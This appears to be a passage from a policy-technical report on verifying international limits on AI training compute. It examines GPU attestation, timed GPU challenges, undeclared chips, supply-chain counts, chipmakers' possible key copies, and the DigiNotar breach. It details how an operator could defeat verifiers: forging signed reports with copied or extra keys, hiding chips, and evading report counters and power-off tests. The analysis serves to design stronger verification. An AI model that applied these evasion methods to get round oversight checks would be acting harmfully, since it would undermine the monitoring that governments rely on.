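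These tools are still new. CHIPS Alliance (2026) reported in August that early adopters could already use the procedure through an extension format in SPDM, the standard protocol for such exchanges. It expected SPDM 1.5 to include the procedure directly, and Caliptra to adopt it. The Open Compute draft still has blank sections, including the one on confidential computing.

Everything therefore depends on the first check, and the draft notes that an issuer may be able to use other signals at that point besides the vendor's certificate. One such signal could come from the data centre's operator. Rezabek and colleagues combine the chipmaker's evidence with evidence from a second security chip, certified by the cloud provider, to show that a machine is in the provider's data centre. They argue that a provider wouldn't risk its reputation and future revenue by attacking its own machines. A bank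 choosing a cloud company can reasonably rely on that argument, but in an inspection the provider may be the suspect, or may answer to the government that is. Having an inspector beside the chip during enrolment would be a better signal, but it requires access to the site.

### Work that only a GPU can finish in time

Someone with an extra key can sign quickly without a chip, but still needs a real GPU to multiply large matrices quickly. A verifier could therefore give each declared chip a task like this with a time limit. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) developed four tests of this kind in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, while looking for a way to tell how busy a GPU is without trusting the GPU, its firmware or the computer it is plugged into.

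The simplest test is a search puzzle like those used in cryptocurrency mining, in which the GPU has to find an input whose hash falls below a target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the GPU needs 1/p attempts on average, while the verifier needs only one hash to check the answer. Solving times depend on luck and follow an exponential distribution, so an honest GPU will take more than three times the average on about 5% of puzzles. Another test uses a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before. Extra processors can't shorten the chain, and solving times are much more regular.

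The third test uses matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training and running large models. On an H100, the researchers used square matrices with 32,768 rows. Multiplying two of these takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, or 0.07 seconds at 10^15 operations a second. A laptop running at 10^12 would need more than a minute. If the GPU returns C as the product of A and B, the verifier can check it by picking a random vector v and comparing A(Bv) with Cv. Each comparison catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so the researchers' five comparisons would miss one at most 1 time in 32. Together the five take about 2,000 times fewer operations than repeating the multiplication.

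The last test targets memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's fast memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that depends on the data and a new nonce. In 550 trials, GPUs that held the data in their own memory finished more than 350 milliseconds sooner than GPUs that had to fetch it from the server's ordinary memory. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter language model on the same GPU, the model pushed some of the test data out, and the resulting delay revealed that the model was there.

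The memory test would defeat the simplest version of the fraud, in which a program on an ordinary server answers for 100 missing GPUs, because the program would need 100 separate 60 GB blocks in memory as fast as a GPU's. With the matrix test, the verifier would have to challenge all 10,000 keys at once, since a single H100 could otherwise answer for many keys in turn. Under either the memory test or a simultaneous matrix test, the operator would need about as many real GPUs as it has declared.

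In the example, though, the 100 chips in the other building are genuine H100s, and they can do the timed work while the program with the extra keys signs clean reports about their firmware. The tests show that a GPU did the work but don't connect that GPU to the key that signs the report. Monfared and colleagues use small differences in rounding to recognise the model of GPU, but they can't distinguish individual chips of the same model, and they treat help from an identical GPU as acceptable. Distance wouldn't reveal the other building either, because a signal takes only about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, which is small compared with a gap of 350 milliseconds.

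Those chips can train between challenges. If the tests took one second in every minute, the operator would reach 10^24 operations in about 118 days instead of 116. The memory test restricts the operator more, because the verifier's data fills 60 of an H100's 80 GB. The remaining 20 GB per chip still adds up to 2,000 GB across 100 chips. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes for each parameter, plus working space, so this could be enough for a model with tens of billions of parameters.

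A verifier could close the gap by testing continuously. Monfared and colleagues found that a GPU solves puzzles more slowly when it is also running a language model, so the timings would reveal an operator that tried to do both. But honest operators want to run language models too, and in the trials continuous puzzles noticeably slowed legitimate work and drew more power. The researchers left error rates for later work, and these would matter a great deal at scale. If each chip were challenged once a minute on average, 10,000 chips would produce 14.4 million results a day, and a false alarm rate of one in a million would mean about 14 false accusations daily.

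Using the chips' ordinary work as the test would be less wasteful. Gloria Z suggests checking whether a GPU has the weights of its declared model in memory, since an honest operator would keep them there anyway. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a broader approach, compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, the verifier re-runs samples of that work, and the two compare the verified total with what the chips could have done. The operator passes if the remaining capacity is too small for a forbidden training run.

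These accounts would have to balance to within 1% to expose 100 extra keys among 10,000, and present methods seem far from that. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify*, an operator declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest operator could instead claim repeated calculations that never took place, making 9,900 chips appear to have done the work of 10,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes sensors outside the chips to measure their power draw, among other things. The 100 missing chips would reduce the building's power consumption by about 1%, which might be measurable, but someone the verifier trusts would have to install the sensors.

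Even perfect accounts would show only that enough hardware was working somewhere. If the operator had another 100 GPUs that nobody knew about, it could have them do the work expected of the extra keys. Many chips might be available for this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. From the remainder, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner.

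## Can certificates reveal chips that were never declared?

Many of the chips with no known owner probably have genuine certificates, but an undeclared chip doesn't have to answer a challenge. A signature can therefore help show that a declared chip is as described, but not that no other chips exist.

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that an operator is hiding chips. It challenges all 10,000 declared chips, and every one passes. If the operator runs its declared chips honestly and keeps the hidden ones silent, this result is equally likely with or without hidden chips. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two likelihoods, which is 1, so the probability stays at 20%. It would still be 20% after a year of daily checks.

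*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats checking declared chips and ruling out hidden ones as separate goals. It argues that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If checks on declared chips caught 99% of violations and searches for hidden chips caught 30%, a sensible cheat would hide chips and face a 30% risk of being caught, even if the checks on declared chips improved to 99.9%.

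### Ordinary, secret and uncertified chips

The simplest case is a chip that the chipmaker certified, recorded and sold as usual, but that the operator did not declare. It can train models, and it would pass an offline check if anyone ran one. The operator can also keep it in reserve and declare it later as a new purchase.

A secretly certified chip also has a valid certificate, but the chipmaker, or someone at one of its factories, kept it out of the reported output. The verifier's program can't distinguish it from an ordinary chip. Unlike an extra key, it is real hardware, so it would also pass the timed tests that only a GPU can finish.

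An uncertified chip is one that never received a certificate the verifier recognises. Someone might have taken it from the production line before provisioning, or it might come from a chipmaker outside the agreement. It would fail an offline check, but it doesn't need a certificate to run, so it could still train a model at a site that inspectors don't visit.

### When a hidden chip needs a certificate

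A certificate would matter more if chips needed permission to work. Under offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed licence. If the verifier issued licences only to device keys on its own list, a hidden chip would become useless when its last licence ran out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes a milder version, in which a small, known set of the operator's own chips grants the licences while the verifier monitors those chips' communications. The verifier would then know about every licence granted, though it couldn't refuse one.

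Certificates could also control which chips work together. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses adding a secure processor to each chip to control which other chips it communicates with. How much this would restrict a hidden chip depends on whether the processors accept any certificate from the chipmaker or only keys that the verifier has enrolled.

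| Undeclared chip | In the chipmaker's sales records | Passes an offline check | Works if chips need any valid certificate | Works if chips need an enrolled key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chip left off the list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Secretly certified chip | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uncertified chip | Usually no | No | No | No |

The last two columns assume that every chip enforces the rule. Current chips don't, and owners could decline a firmware update that added tracking, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft treaty that sets the 10^24 threshold. A dishonest chipmaker could also leave the lock out of a secret batch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that locked chips offer technical assurance only after the verifier has found the chip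 factories, and perhaps the older clusters. Licensing would therefore replace part of the search for data centres with a search for factories, which are fewer and harder to hide.

### What the chipmaker's records can show

If the chipmaker is honest, its records can expose a dishonest operator. Suppose the records list 15,000 chips shipped to an operator that declares 10,000. The operator then has to show that it sold, stored or destroyed the other 5,000.

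The draft treaty is designed to make such comparisons possible. It covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of these chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had overseen its destruction, which would guard against false reports of breakage.

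Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs since 2023. When NVIDIA catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Comparing the two figures revealed a gap of about 50,000 GPUs but not where they were, and Epoch AI's model allows that none may have gone to China.

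Sales records also become less useful once the first buyer passes the chips on. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to a front company, which sent servers on to China. An accurate record of the sale to that company could still give the wrong location. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

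To find out where chips are now, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tracking random samples of them from manufacture to destruction. If h of the N chips on a list are missing and inspectors ask to see n at random, their chance of finding at least one missing is roughly 1 − (1 − h/N)^n. With 100 missing out of 10,000, a sample of 300 would give them a 95% chance. This works only if they sample from the chipmaker's production list, because the operator's declarations would omit the undeclared chips and inspectors would find all 300 they asked to see.

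Serial numbers could provide another estimate if the chipmaker assigned them in sequence. Allied statisticians used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from captured tanks. For a random sample of k items whose highest number is m, the standard estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. If the highest number among 50 chips were 9,803, the estimate would be about 9,998. But the chips an operator chooses to show aren't a random sample, and a chipmaker that expected this test could give its secret chips numbers from a different range.

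A dishonest chipmaker can defeat all of these comparisons because it writes the certificate log, serial numbers and sales records itself, and can omit the same 50,000 chips from all three. The verifier needs figures from someone else to catch the omission.

### Counting the parts that go into chips

Other companies make NVIDIA's chips and keep their own records. A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A packaging plant joins the working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data quickly enough for AI work.

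Few companies can make or package the parts of an advanced AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates packaging, while three companies make the memory. *Mechanisms to Verify* counts fewer than 20 factories that produce cutting-edge AI chips, and suggests that inspectors audit their inventories. The draft treaty would require monitoring of memory and logic production, testing, packaging and assembly, and would halt production wherever monitoring wasn't possible.

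Each of these inputs limits how many chips a company could have made. For a chip with one logic die,

*N ≤ min(W × d × y, M × z / s, P)*

where W is the number of wafers, d the number of dies on each and y the share that work. M is the number of memory stacks, z the share of those that work, s the number each chip needs and P the number of packages the plants can complete. To hide chips from this calculation, a chipmaker would need false figures for whichever input was scarcest.

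AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* makes an estimate of this kind for China. It forecasts that Chinese companies will produce about 7 million HBM dies in 2026. Assuming a 70% yield and eight stacks per chip, it calculates that this would be enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. The arithmetic works only if each "die" is a complete stack, which normally contains eight or more memory dies. If the 7 million are single dies, they would supply fewer than 80,000 chips.

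Small errors in the yield also matter. If the 7 million figure counts stacks, a yield of 75% would allow about 44,000 more chips than a yield of 70%. A company that reported 70% when its true yield was 75% could hide those chips as manufacturing waste. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about six hours. Inspectors would have to count the rejected parts as well as the finished chips.

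They would also need to know what was in storage when counting began. *The H20 Problem*, by the US think tank IFP, reports that Huawei stockpiled logic dies and high-bandwidth memory before US export controls took effect. It also says that TSMC helped produce more than three million advanced dies for Chinese companies, sometimes in breach of US rules. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei still relies mainly on stockpiled foreign memory, so a count of China's current memory production would miss many of the chips Huawei could assemble.

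Factory boundaries can mislead inspectors too. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes two factory buildings in China connected by a bridge that carries wafers. They operate as one factory, but US regulators treat them separately. One is under trade restrictions and makes advanced chips, while the other is allowed to import equipment because it officially runs only older processes. Inspectors who counted wafers in only one building could miss those that crossed the bridge.

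Even so, these counts test a chipmaker's honesty in a way its own records can't. To hide 50,000 chips, NVIDIA would need TSMC and a memory supplier, probably in another country, to leave matching quantities out of their counts. Shortages make this harder. IFP notes that suppliers described all the main inputs as severely oversubscribed in 2026, with some customers offering to pay double. Parts for a secret batch would therefore probably have to come out of another customer's order.

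The counts would be less independent if one government controlled every stage. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei, with close state support, is trying to build domestic capacity for logic, memory and packaging. If it succeeds, the Chinese government could tell every supplier to omit the same chips from its records, and a foreign verifier would lose most of the benefit of comparing those records.

### Searching for chips that already exist

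Production monitoring can't count chips made before it starts. For these, the draft treaty combines several years of sales records with satellite images, electricity data, interviews and inspections. The table gives the draft's estimates for clusters of different sizes, measured by the number of H100s with the same computing power.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When the draft expects to register such clusters | Value of satellite and aerial images to foreign verifiers |
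|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None listed |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None listed |

The schedule roughly matches the time each cluster would need for a forbidden training run, except that the largest could finish one within hours. The clusters that satellites can't identify would need months or years, so the verifier has longer to find them by other means.

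Koopmanschap and Barten explain why the images become less useful for smaller data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In the study they rely on, an image classifier found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

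An operator could try to hide a large cluster by splitting it across smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify* considers a training run spread over 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could probably hide it. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a determined government could afford it. The report therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding the sites later.

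A government could also disguise larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a training run on 100,000 H100s under the sea. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a serious problem because technicians can't reach equipment in a sealed capsule on the seabed. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely.

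*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because searches can fail in so many ways. It gives more weight to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These could also help against a dishonest chipmaker, since people at several companies would probably have to keep a secret batch hidden. Their usefulness depends on how many people know about the batch and how loyal those people are, and a government could choose them carefully and keep them under surveillance.

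If monitoring covered every new chip, verifiers would only have to find those that existed when the agreement began. AI chips typically last a few years, so the hidden stock would shrink as chips failed. But training methods are improving, and *Mechanisms to Verify* cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, 1,000 hidden chips could do after two years what would have taken about 9,000 at the start.

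## Could the chipmaker hold copies of the keys inside real chips?

An operator that declared all its chips could still cheat if it had copies of their keys, because a program with a copied key can sign reports in the real chip's name. Intel holds secrets from which it can derive the signing keys of many of its server processors, and AMD probably does too. It is unclear from NVIDIA's public description whether the company could hold copies of the keys in its AI chips.

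### Three ways to give a chip its key

A chipmaker doesn't need a chip's private key to certify the chip. The chip can generate the key pair itself, keep the private key d and hand over only the public key Q, which is all that goes into the certificate. Whether anyone could copy d depends on how the key is made. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from Flashbots, an Ethereum cryptocurrency research organisation, compares three ways of making the key.

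In key injection, a machine outside the chip generates the key and writes it in, often by burning it into electronic fuses, circuit elements that each store one bit permanently. Anyone who controls that machine or handles the key on its way to the chip can keep a copy. Flashbots rejects the method for this reason.

A chipmaker that injects keys may promise to delete its copies, but outsiders would find that hard to check. A private key on the P-384 curve takes up 48 bytes, so the keys of all 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate would fit in less than a gigabyte. The factory could even delete every key and still recover them all if it had calculated each one from the chip's serial number and a single 32-byte master secret, instead of drawing it at random. The keys would still look random to anyone without that secret.

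A chip can instead generate its own key from the random electrical noise in its circuits. Flashbots suggests storing the key in a memory block whose only input wires come from the noise source, so no outside machine can write a key there. The chip would also have to shut off every other way of reading the noise source, including the connections engineers use for testing. According to the essay, Apple takes this approach with the security processor in its devices and stores the key in fuses.

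If the test connections stayed open, someone could still read the key through them. Flashbots notes that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery. A subcontractor could therefore get a copy without the chipmaker's knowledge. With noise-based generation, the chip can make its key after it reaches its operator, so the people who handled it earlier would have had no key to copy.

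The chipmaker also designs the noise source and could rig it. The circuit might encrypt the chip's serial number under a secret key and output the result as noise. Flashbots points out that a verifier can sample a noise source and check that its output has the right distribution, which would catch a faulty circuit. But the output of a good cipher also has the right distribution, so a rigged circuit would pass. To detect the rigging, someone would have to examine the circuit itself.

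The remaining method is the physically unclonable function, which derives the key from accidental differences between chips. Flashbots lists three claims that the method depends on: no factory can make two identical circuits, anyone who opens the chip to read the circuit destroys the key, and the differences contain enough randomness. The circuit's raw output varies slightly between readings, so most designs add error correction to recover the same key each time.

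This protects against someone who cuts a finished chip open, but not necessarily against someone who reads the key electronically at the factory. The key exists as soon as the factory has made the circuit, so everyone who handles the chip while its test connections still work has a chance to read it. A chip with such a circuit can also hold a key that its maker knows. Intel's patents, for example, describe using the circuit to decrypt a key stored in the fuses, and the factory may have written that key. Flashbots favours combining the circuit with a noise source, so that an attacker would have to obtain two keys.

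### The secrets Intel keeps

An Intel processor with SGX has two 128-bit secrets in its fuses. The seal secret helps encrypt data that programs store on disk. The provisioning secret is used to derive the key that authenticates the processor's attestation reports, so an inspectorate would depend on that secret.

Intel generates the provisioning secret in a dedicated facility, injects it into the chip at the factory and keeps a copy in a database. It uses the copy for routine certification. A processor's signing key changes with its security version, and Intel has to certify the new public key each time. Intel can calculate that public key from the stored secret without receiving any data from the machine, so its service can issue certificates for single-processor servers that have never registered with it.

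Intel treats the seal secret differently. It says that it generates this secret at random, burns it into the fuses and then removes all traces from its own systems. According to some outside accounts, the processor generates the secret internally, but then Intel would have had no traces to remove. Customers have to take Intel's word for the deletion. Even if Intel does delete the secret, that protects only customers' stored data, because forging an attestation report doesn't require the seal secret.

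Intel can obtain copies of the keys in servers with two or more processors, even though the servers generate those keys themselves. According to Intel, the processors in such a server share a set of platform keys, which they generate when someone assembles the machine. The factory can't have kept a copy, but Intel's system doesn't recognise keys made in the field, so the server has to register. It encrypts the keys behind its attestation so that only the registration service can read them, and sends them to Intel. Intel checks that each processor is genuine and, if the operator has registered directly, stores the keys.

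The operator can choose indirect registration instead. Intel's service then uses the keys to calculate the public key for the certificate and discards them immediately. The certificate's CachedKeys flag records whether Intel stored the keys. An inspectorate could insist on certificates in which the flag is "false", but the flag is only Intel's signed statement about its own database. The service still receives the keys, and receives them again when the server needs new certificates after a major security update.

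A developer called Anandakumar asked on Intel's forum why the server couldn't send a hash of the key instead. An Intel employee replied that only the provisioning keys leave the server and the seal keys stay behind, but didn't say why a hash wouldn't do. One reason is that Intel couldn't calculate a public key from a hash. But the server could send the public key itself, with a new one after each update. Intel could then certify each public key without seeing the private key.

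The usual way to get a public key Q = dG is to calculate the private key d first, so anyone who holds these root secrets and knows Intel's method can almost certainly produce the private signing keys too. These signing keys belong to main processors, not AI chips, but in many AI servers those processors run the software that checks the GPUs.

### How AMD's keys follow the firmware

An AMD processor derives the signing key for each firmware version from secrets in its fuses. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes the derivation as one-way, meaning it is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Hash chains are a common way to build such a derivation, and Intel uses one in SGX.

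Suppose the highest possible firmware version is 255 and the chip's fuses give it a secret S₂₅₅. Hashing that secret once gives S₂₅₄, hashing it twice gives S₂₅₃, and in general

*S_v = H^(255 − v)(S₂₅₅)*

where H is the hash function and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies it. Hardware or permanent boot code does the hashing and gives the firmware only the secret for its own version. If attackers break into version 5 and steal S₅, they can hash it again to get S₄, but they can't work backwards to S₆. Updating the chip to version 6 therefore gives it a secret that the attackers don't have. One more one-way step turns S_v into the signing key, so that a leaked signing key doesn't reveal the key for any other version.

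*AMD SEV-SNP* reports that AMD's derivation has the last of these properties. A chain of this kind would explain that. The primer also reports that the version number covers four pieces of firmware on two generations of AMD's server processors and five on newer ones. A design based on hash chains might use one chain for each piece and combine the results.

AMD has to certify the public key for every combination of firmware versions in use. It could keep each chip's secrets, or something derived from them, and calculate the keys when it needs them. It could also have calculated all the public keys at the factory and deleted the secrets. With 20 versions of each of four pieces of firmware, that would be 160,000 public keys per chip, or about 16 megabytes. A million chips would need 16 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Alternatively, each chip could send AMD its new public key after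 an update, signed with the old key.

Some cryptocurrency wallets use another technique that would also let the chipmaker avoid keeping private keys. The private key for version v is d + t, where t is a number that both the chip and the chipmaker can calculate for that version. The matching public key is Q + tG. A chipmaker that kept only Q and what it needs to calculate t could certify every version without knowing d.

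So AMD doesn't have to hold the secrets, but it probably does. After a firmware update, AMD's distribution service takes time to make the new certificates available, and processors can keep signing with the previous version's key in the meantime. This is consistent with AMD calculating the new keys centrally from stored secrets, which is also the simplest of these arrangements. But this is an inference from how the service behaves, not AMD's own account.

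AMD certainly holds the seeds for a second type of key, which it offers to cloud companies. This key replaces the chip's own signing key, and its certificate omits the chip's identifier so that customers can't tell which processor they are using. An inspectorate would have good reason to refuse these keys, since they would prevent it from counting processors and would depend on AMD's seeds.

An attack on an earlier generation shows what someone can do with such a seed. Researchers combined a flaw in the start-up code with missing protection on the fuses to extract the seed behind the signing key, using software alone. They could then forge reports for any firmware version. A later patch fixed the start-up flaw, but it couldn't change a seed that had already been copied. Someone who took a seed from AMD's database could forge the same reports without attacking the chip.

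### What NVIDIA's description leaves out

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that the company fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. Gu and colleagues give a similar account of the H100. Neither description specifies how the key is generated. A factory machine could have generated it and written it into the GPU, or the GPU could have generated it from noise and burned it into its own fuses.

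NVIDIA's assurance is about what can access the key inside the GPU. It would be true whether the GPU generated the key itself or a factory database held a copy.

NVIDIA has less reason than Intel or AMD to keep a copy of the private key, because an H100's device key never changes and NVIDIA needs the public key only once, for one certificate. But if a machine outside the GPU generated the key, that machine had the private key at least briefly, even if NVIDIA had no later use for it.

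| Signing key | Where it comes from | What the chipmaker holds |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, single-processor server | Provisioning secret in the fuses | A copy of the secret |
| Intel, multi-processor server registered directly | Keys the server generates at assembly | A copy of the keys |
| Intel, multi-processor server registered indirectly | Keys the server generates at assembly | Nothing lasting, according to Intel |
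| AMD, the chip's own key | Secrets in the fuses and firmware versions | Probably the secrets or something derived from them |
| AMD, the key for cloud companies | A seed that AMD maintains | The seed |
| NVIDIA H100 | Device key in the fuses | Unknown |

### What someone could do with a copy

Suppose the operator with 10,000 H100s has declared all of them and the verifier has enrolled their keys. Someone with access to the factory's records sends the operator copies of the keys for 100 of those chips. The operator switches those 100 chips from the required logging firmware to NVIDIA's ordinary firmware and trains a model on them. Whenever the verifier sends one of them a nonce, a program on another computer intercepts it, fills in a report with the approved measurements and signs it with the copy of that chip's key.

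The verifier sees what it would see with 100 extra keys, but this time no chip is missing. An inspector could count 10,000 chips in the hall and match every serial number to the list.

Enrolment doesn't protect against copied keys, because a copied key belongs to a real chip and has been on the verifier's list from the start. An operator that relies on extra keys has to get them enrolled, but it can receive a copied key years after the list has closed and use it the same day. The danger therefore doesn't depend only on the chipmaker's intentions when it made the chips. If the factory kept copies of the keys, a government could seize the database, or a thief could steal it, long after the agreement took effect.

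Copies of the keys also allow a much larger fraud, because the operator can leave all its chips where they are. The keys of all 10,000 chips would take up 480 kilobytes. The operator could then use the whole data centre for a forbidden run and reach 10^24 operations in about 28 hours at full speed, while every report passed. The real GPUs could also do any timed calculation that the verifier set, although the tests would take some of their time and memory.

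Someone could also use a copied key against an honest operator. A state with influence over the chipmaker could supply its own nonce and sign a report listing forbidden firmware in the name of a rival's chip. The signature would be valid, and the rival would have no easy way to show that its chip hadn't produced it. A guilty operator could exploit the same doubt. If an inspectorate published a real report showing forbidden firmware, the operator could claim that the chipmaker had forged it. Once both sides believe that copies may exist, a signed report is weaker evidence of either compliance or a violation.

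### Why a copy leaves no trace

Neither the certificate nor a signature depends on how many people know the private key d, so neither can reveal whether the chipmaker kept a copy. Comparing signatures doesn't help either, because ECDSA uses a new random number each time, which makes two signatures on the same report look different even if the same chip made both.

Copying a key at the factory doesn't change the chip. Flashbots contrasts this with a hardware trojan, a malicious alteration to a chip's circuits. An inspector might find a trojan because it is physically there, while a compromised key may leave no trace. Even an inspector who opened the chip and read the key from its fuses couldn't tell whether anyone had kept a copy.

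Examining the circuits could still show whether a copy had been possible. If the only wires into the key storage came from a reliable noise source, the factory couldn't have injected the key, and an inspector could focus on whether anyone could have read it out. If the chip had an input for outside keys, a copy might exist, but the inspector couldn't tell whether one did. Flashbots therefore concludes that designers should choose key-generation methods that would leave physical evidence of interference.

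The essay also distinguishes attacks with a measurable cost from attacks that only someone's honesty prevents. Extracting a key from a finished chip may require months of expert work or a microscope costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a verifier can compare that expense with what a cheat would gain. Whoever generated the key can keep a copy for almost nothing, so a verifier can't rely on expense to deter them.

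### Signs that a verifier might look for

A verifier might try to detect the use of a copied key by having each chip number its reports and sign the number along with the rest of the report. If the chip and a program using the same key both answered the verifier, two different reports would eventually carry the same number, which would be strong evidence that the key had been copied.

Present designs don't seem to include a running count of reports. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists firmware versions and identifiers among a report's fields, but no count, and Gu and colleagues describe an H100 report as a set of measurements plus data on the driver and firmware. A future chip could add a count, but an operator could avoid a clash between the chip's count and the program's by letting only the program answer. If the chip has signed 5,000 reports when the program takes over, the program can continue from 5,001,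 and the verifier will see an unbroken series.

An inspector who then plugged a laptop directly into the chip would find its count still at 5,000. To hide the gap, the operator could ask the chip for 1,000 unneeded reports before the visit, which would take about 17 minutes at one a second. A surprise visit might catch an operator that hadn't kept the two counts equal, but a careful operator could have the chip sign a report every time the program did.

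Another test is to switch a chip off and see whether reports signed with its key keep arriving. If a report contains a nonce that the verifier sent after the chip lost power, something else must have signed it. This would prove that a second copy of the key exists, but it wouldn't show whether the copy came from the factory or from an attack on the finished chip.

The operator can avoid this as well, because the chip is in its own building. If an inspector asks the operator to switch the chip off, the operator can stop the program at the same moment. Unplanned failures are harder to handle, because a program that kept signing after the chip failed could expose the operator, but the program can check that the chip is running before it signs each report. Even if the inspectorate controlled the power supply and cut it without warning, the program would detect this at its next check and stop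 signing. The test would therefore catch only a careless operator, or someone elsewhere using the copy without knowing whether the chip was running.

The H100 allows a more specific check because it should calculate the same attestation key each time it starts with the same firmware. A verifier could record that key at enrolment and investigate if it changed without a firmware update. Someone who had copied only the device key would have to make up an attestation key, which wouldn't match the record.

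This stops working if the copy includes every fuse value used in the calculation. A holder who knows the method, as NVIDIA does, could then repeat the GPU's steps with the hash of the approved firmware and get the same attestation key. An operator that had the device key before enrolment could also have the program answer from the first day, so the made-up key would be the one on record.

Timing the replies is no more reliable. A small security processor inside a GPU may take longer to sign than a server does, but the program can wait before it replies.

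All these checks look for the use of a copy, so they would miss a database of keys that nobody had used yet. Comparing the public keys of many chips might help a verifier find out whether the chipmaker had been in a position to store keys. If 20 million chips had truly random keys on the P-384 curve, the chance that any two would match is less than 1 in 10^100. A match would mean that a noise source had failed badly or that a machine outside the chips had written the same key twice. Duplicates of the second kind helped to reveal that the manufacturer of Estonia's identity cards had generated some keys outside the cards. A chipmaker that injected a different key into every chip would pass this comparison, even if it had saved them all.

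## Have other key issuers misused or lost such powers?

Banks, hospitals and foreign governments buy AI chips partly because they trust the maker, so a chipmaker caught keeping copies of its customers' keys could lose those customers to a competitor. A chipmaker therefore seems unlikely to risk its business to help one government cheat on one agreement.

Other companies have held comparable powers over web certificates, identity cards, login tokens, SIM cards and cipher machines. Some abused those powers, others lost control of them, and in most cases customers took years to find out.

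### DigiNotar's missing records

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. Browsers worldwide accepted its root keys, so it could certify a key for any website, including sites that weren't its customers. A false certificate for Google resembles an extra key because the signature is genuine but the named holder doesn't have the certified key.

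*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the security firm Fox-IT, describes how an intruder gained this power at DigiNotar. The intruder broke into the company's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate servers on 1 July and first succeeded in issuing a false certificate on 10 July. Someone used one of the false certificates, which covered all of Google's subdomains, to impersonate Google to roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran.

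The certificate passed the ordinary check in those people's browsers. According to a timeline from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security-monitoring group, the fraud came to light around 28 August, when a Chrome user in Iran posted about a warning. Google had built an extra check into Chrome for its own sites, which used information about Google's certificates that didn't come from DigiNotar. A treaty inspector examining a chip for the first time has no such independent information about what its key should be.

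DigiNotar couldn't list the certificates the intruder had made. Fox-IT's *Interim Report* notes that the serial number of the Google certificate was missing from the company's records, so nobody knew how many others were missing. Chrome's developers blocked 247 serial numbers on 30 August. The investigators eventually identified 531 false certificates and still described their list as incomplete.

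The intruder had controlled all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers, which also held their own logs, and had tampered with some of the records. Investigators therefore could not rule out false certificates just because a log had no suspicious entries. The software may even have been able to issue a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a real one, differing only in the key. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers, and that the industry's standards required DigiNotar to revoke them all.

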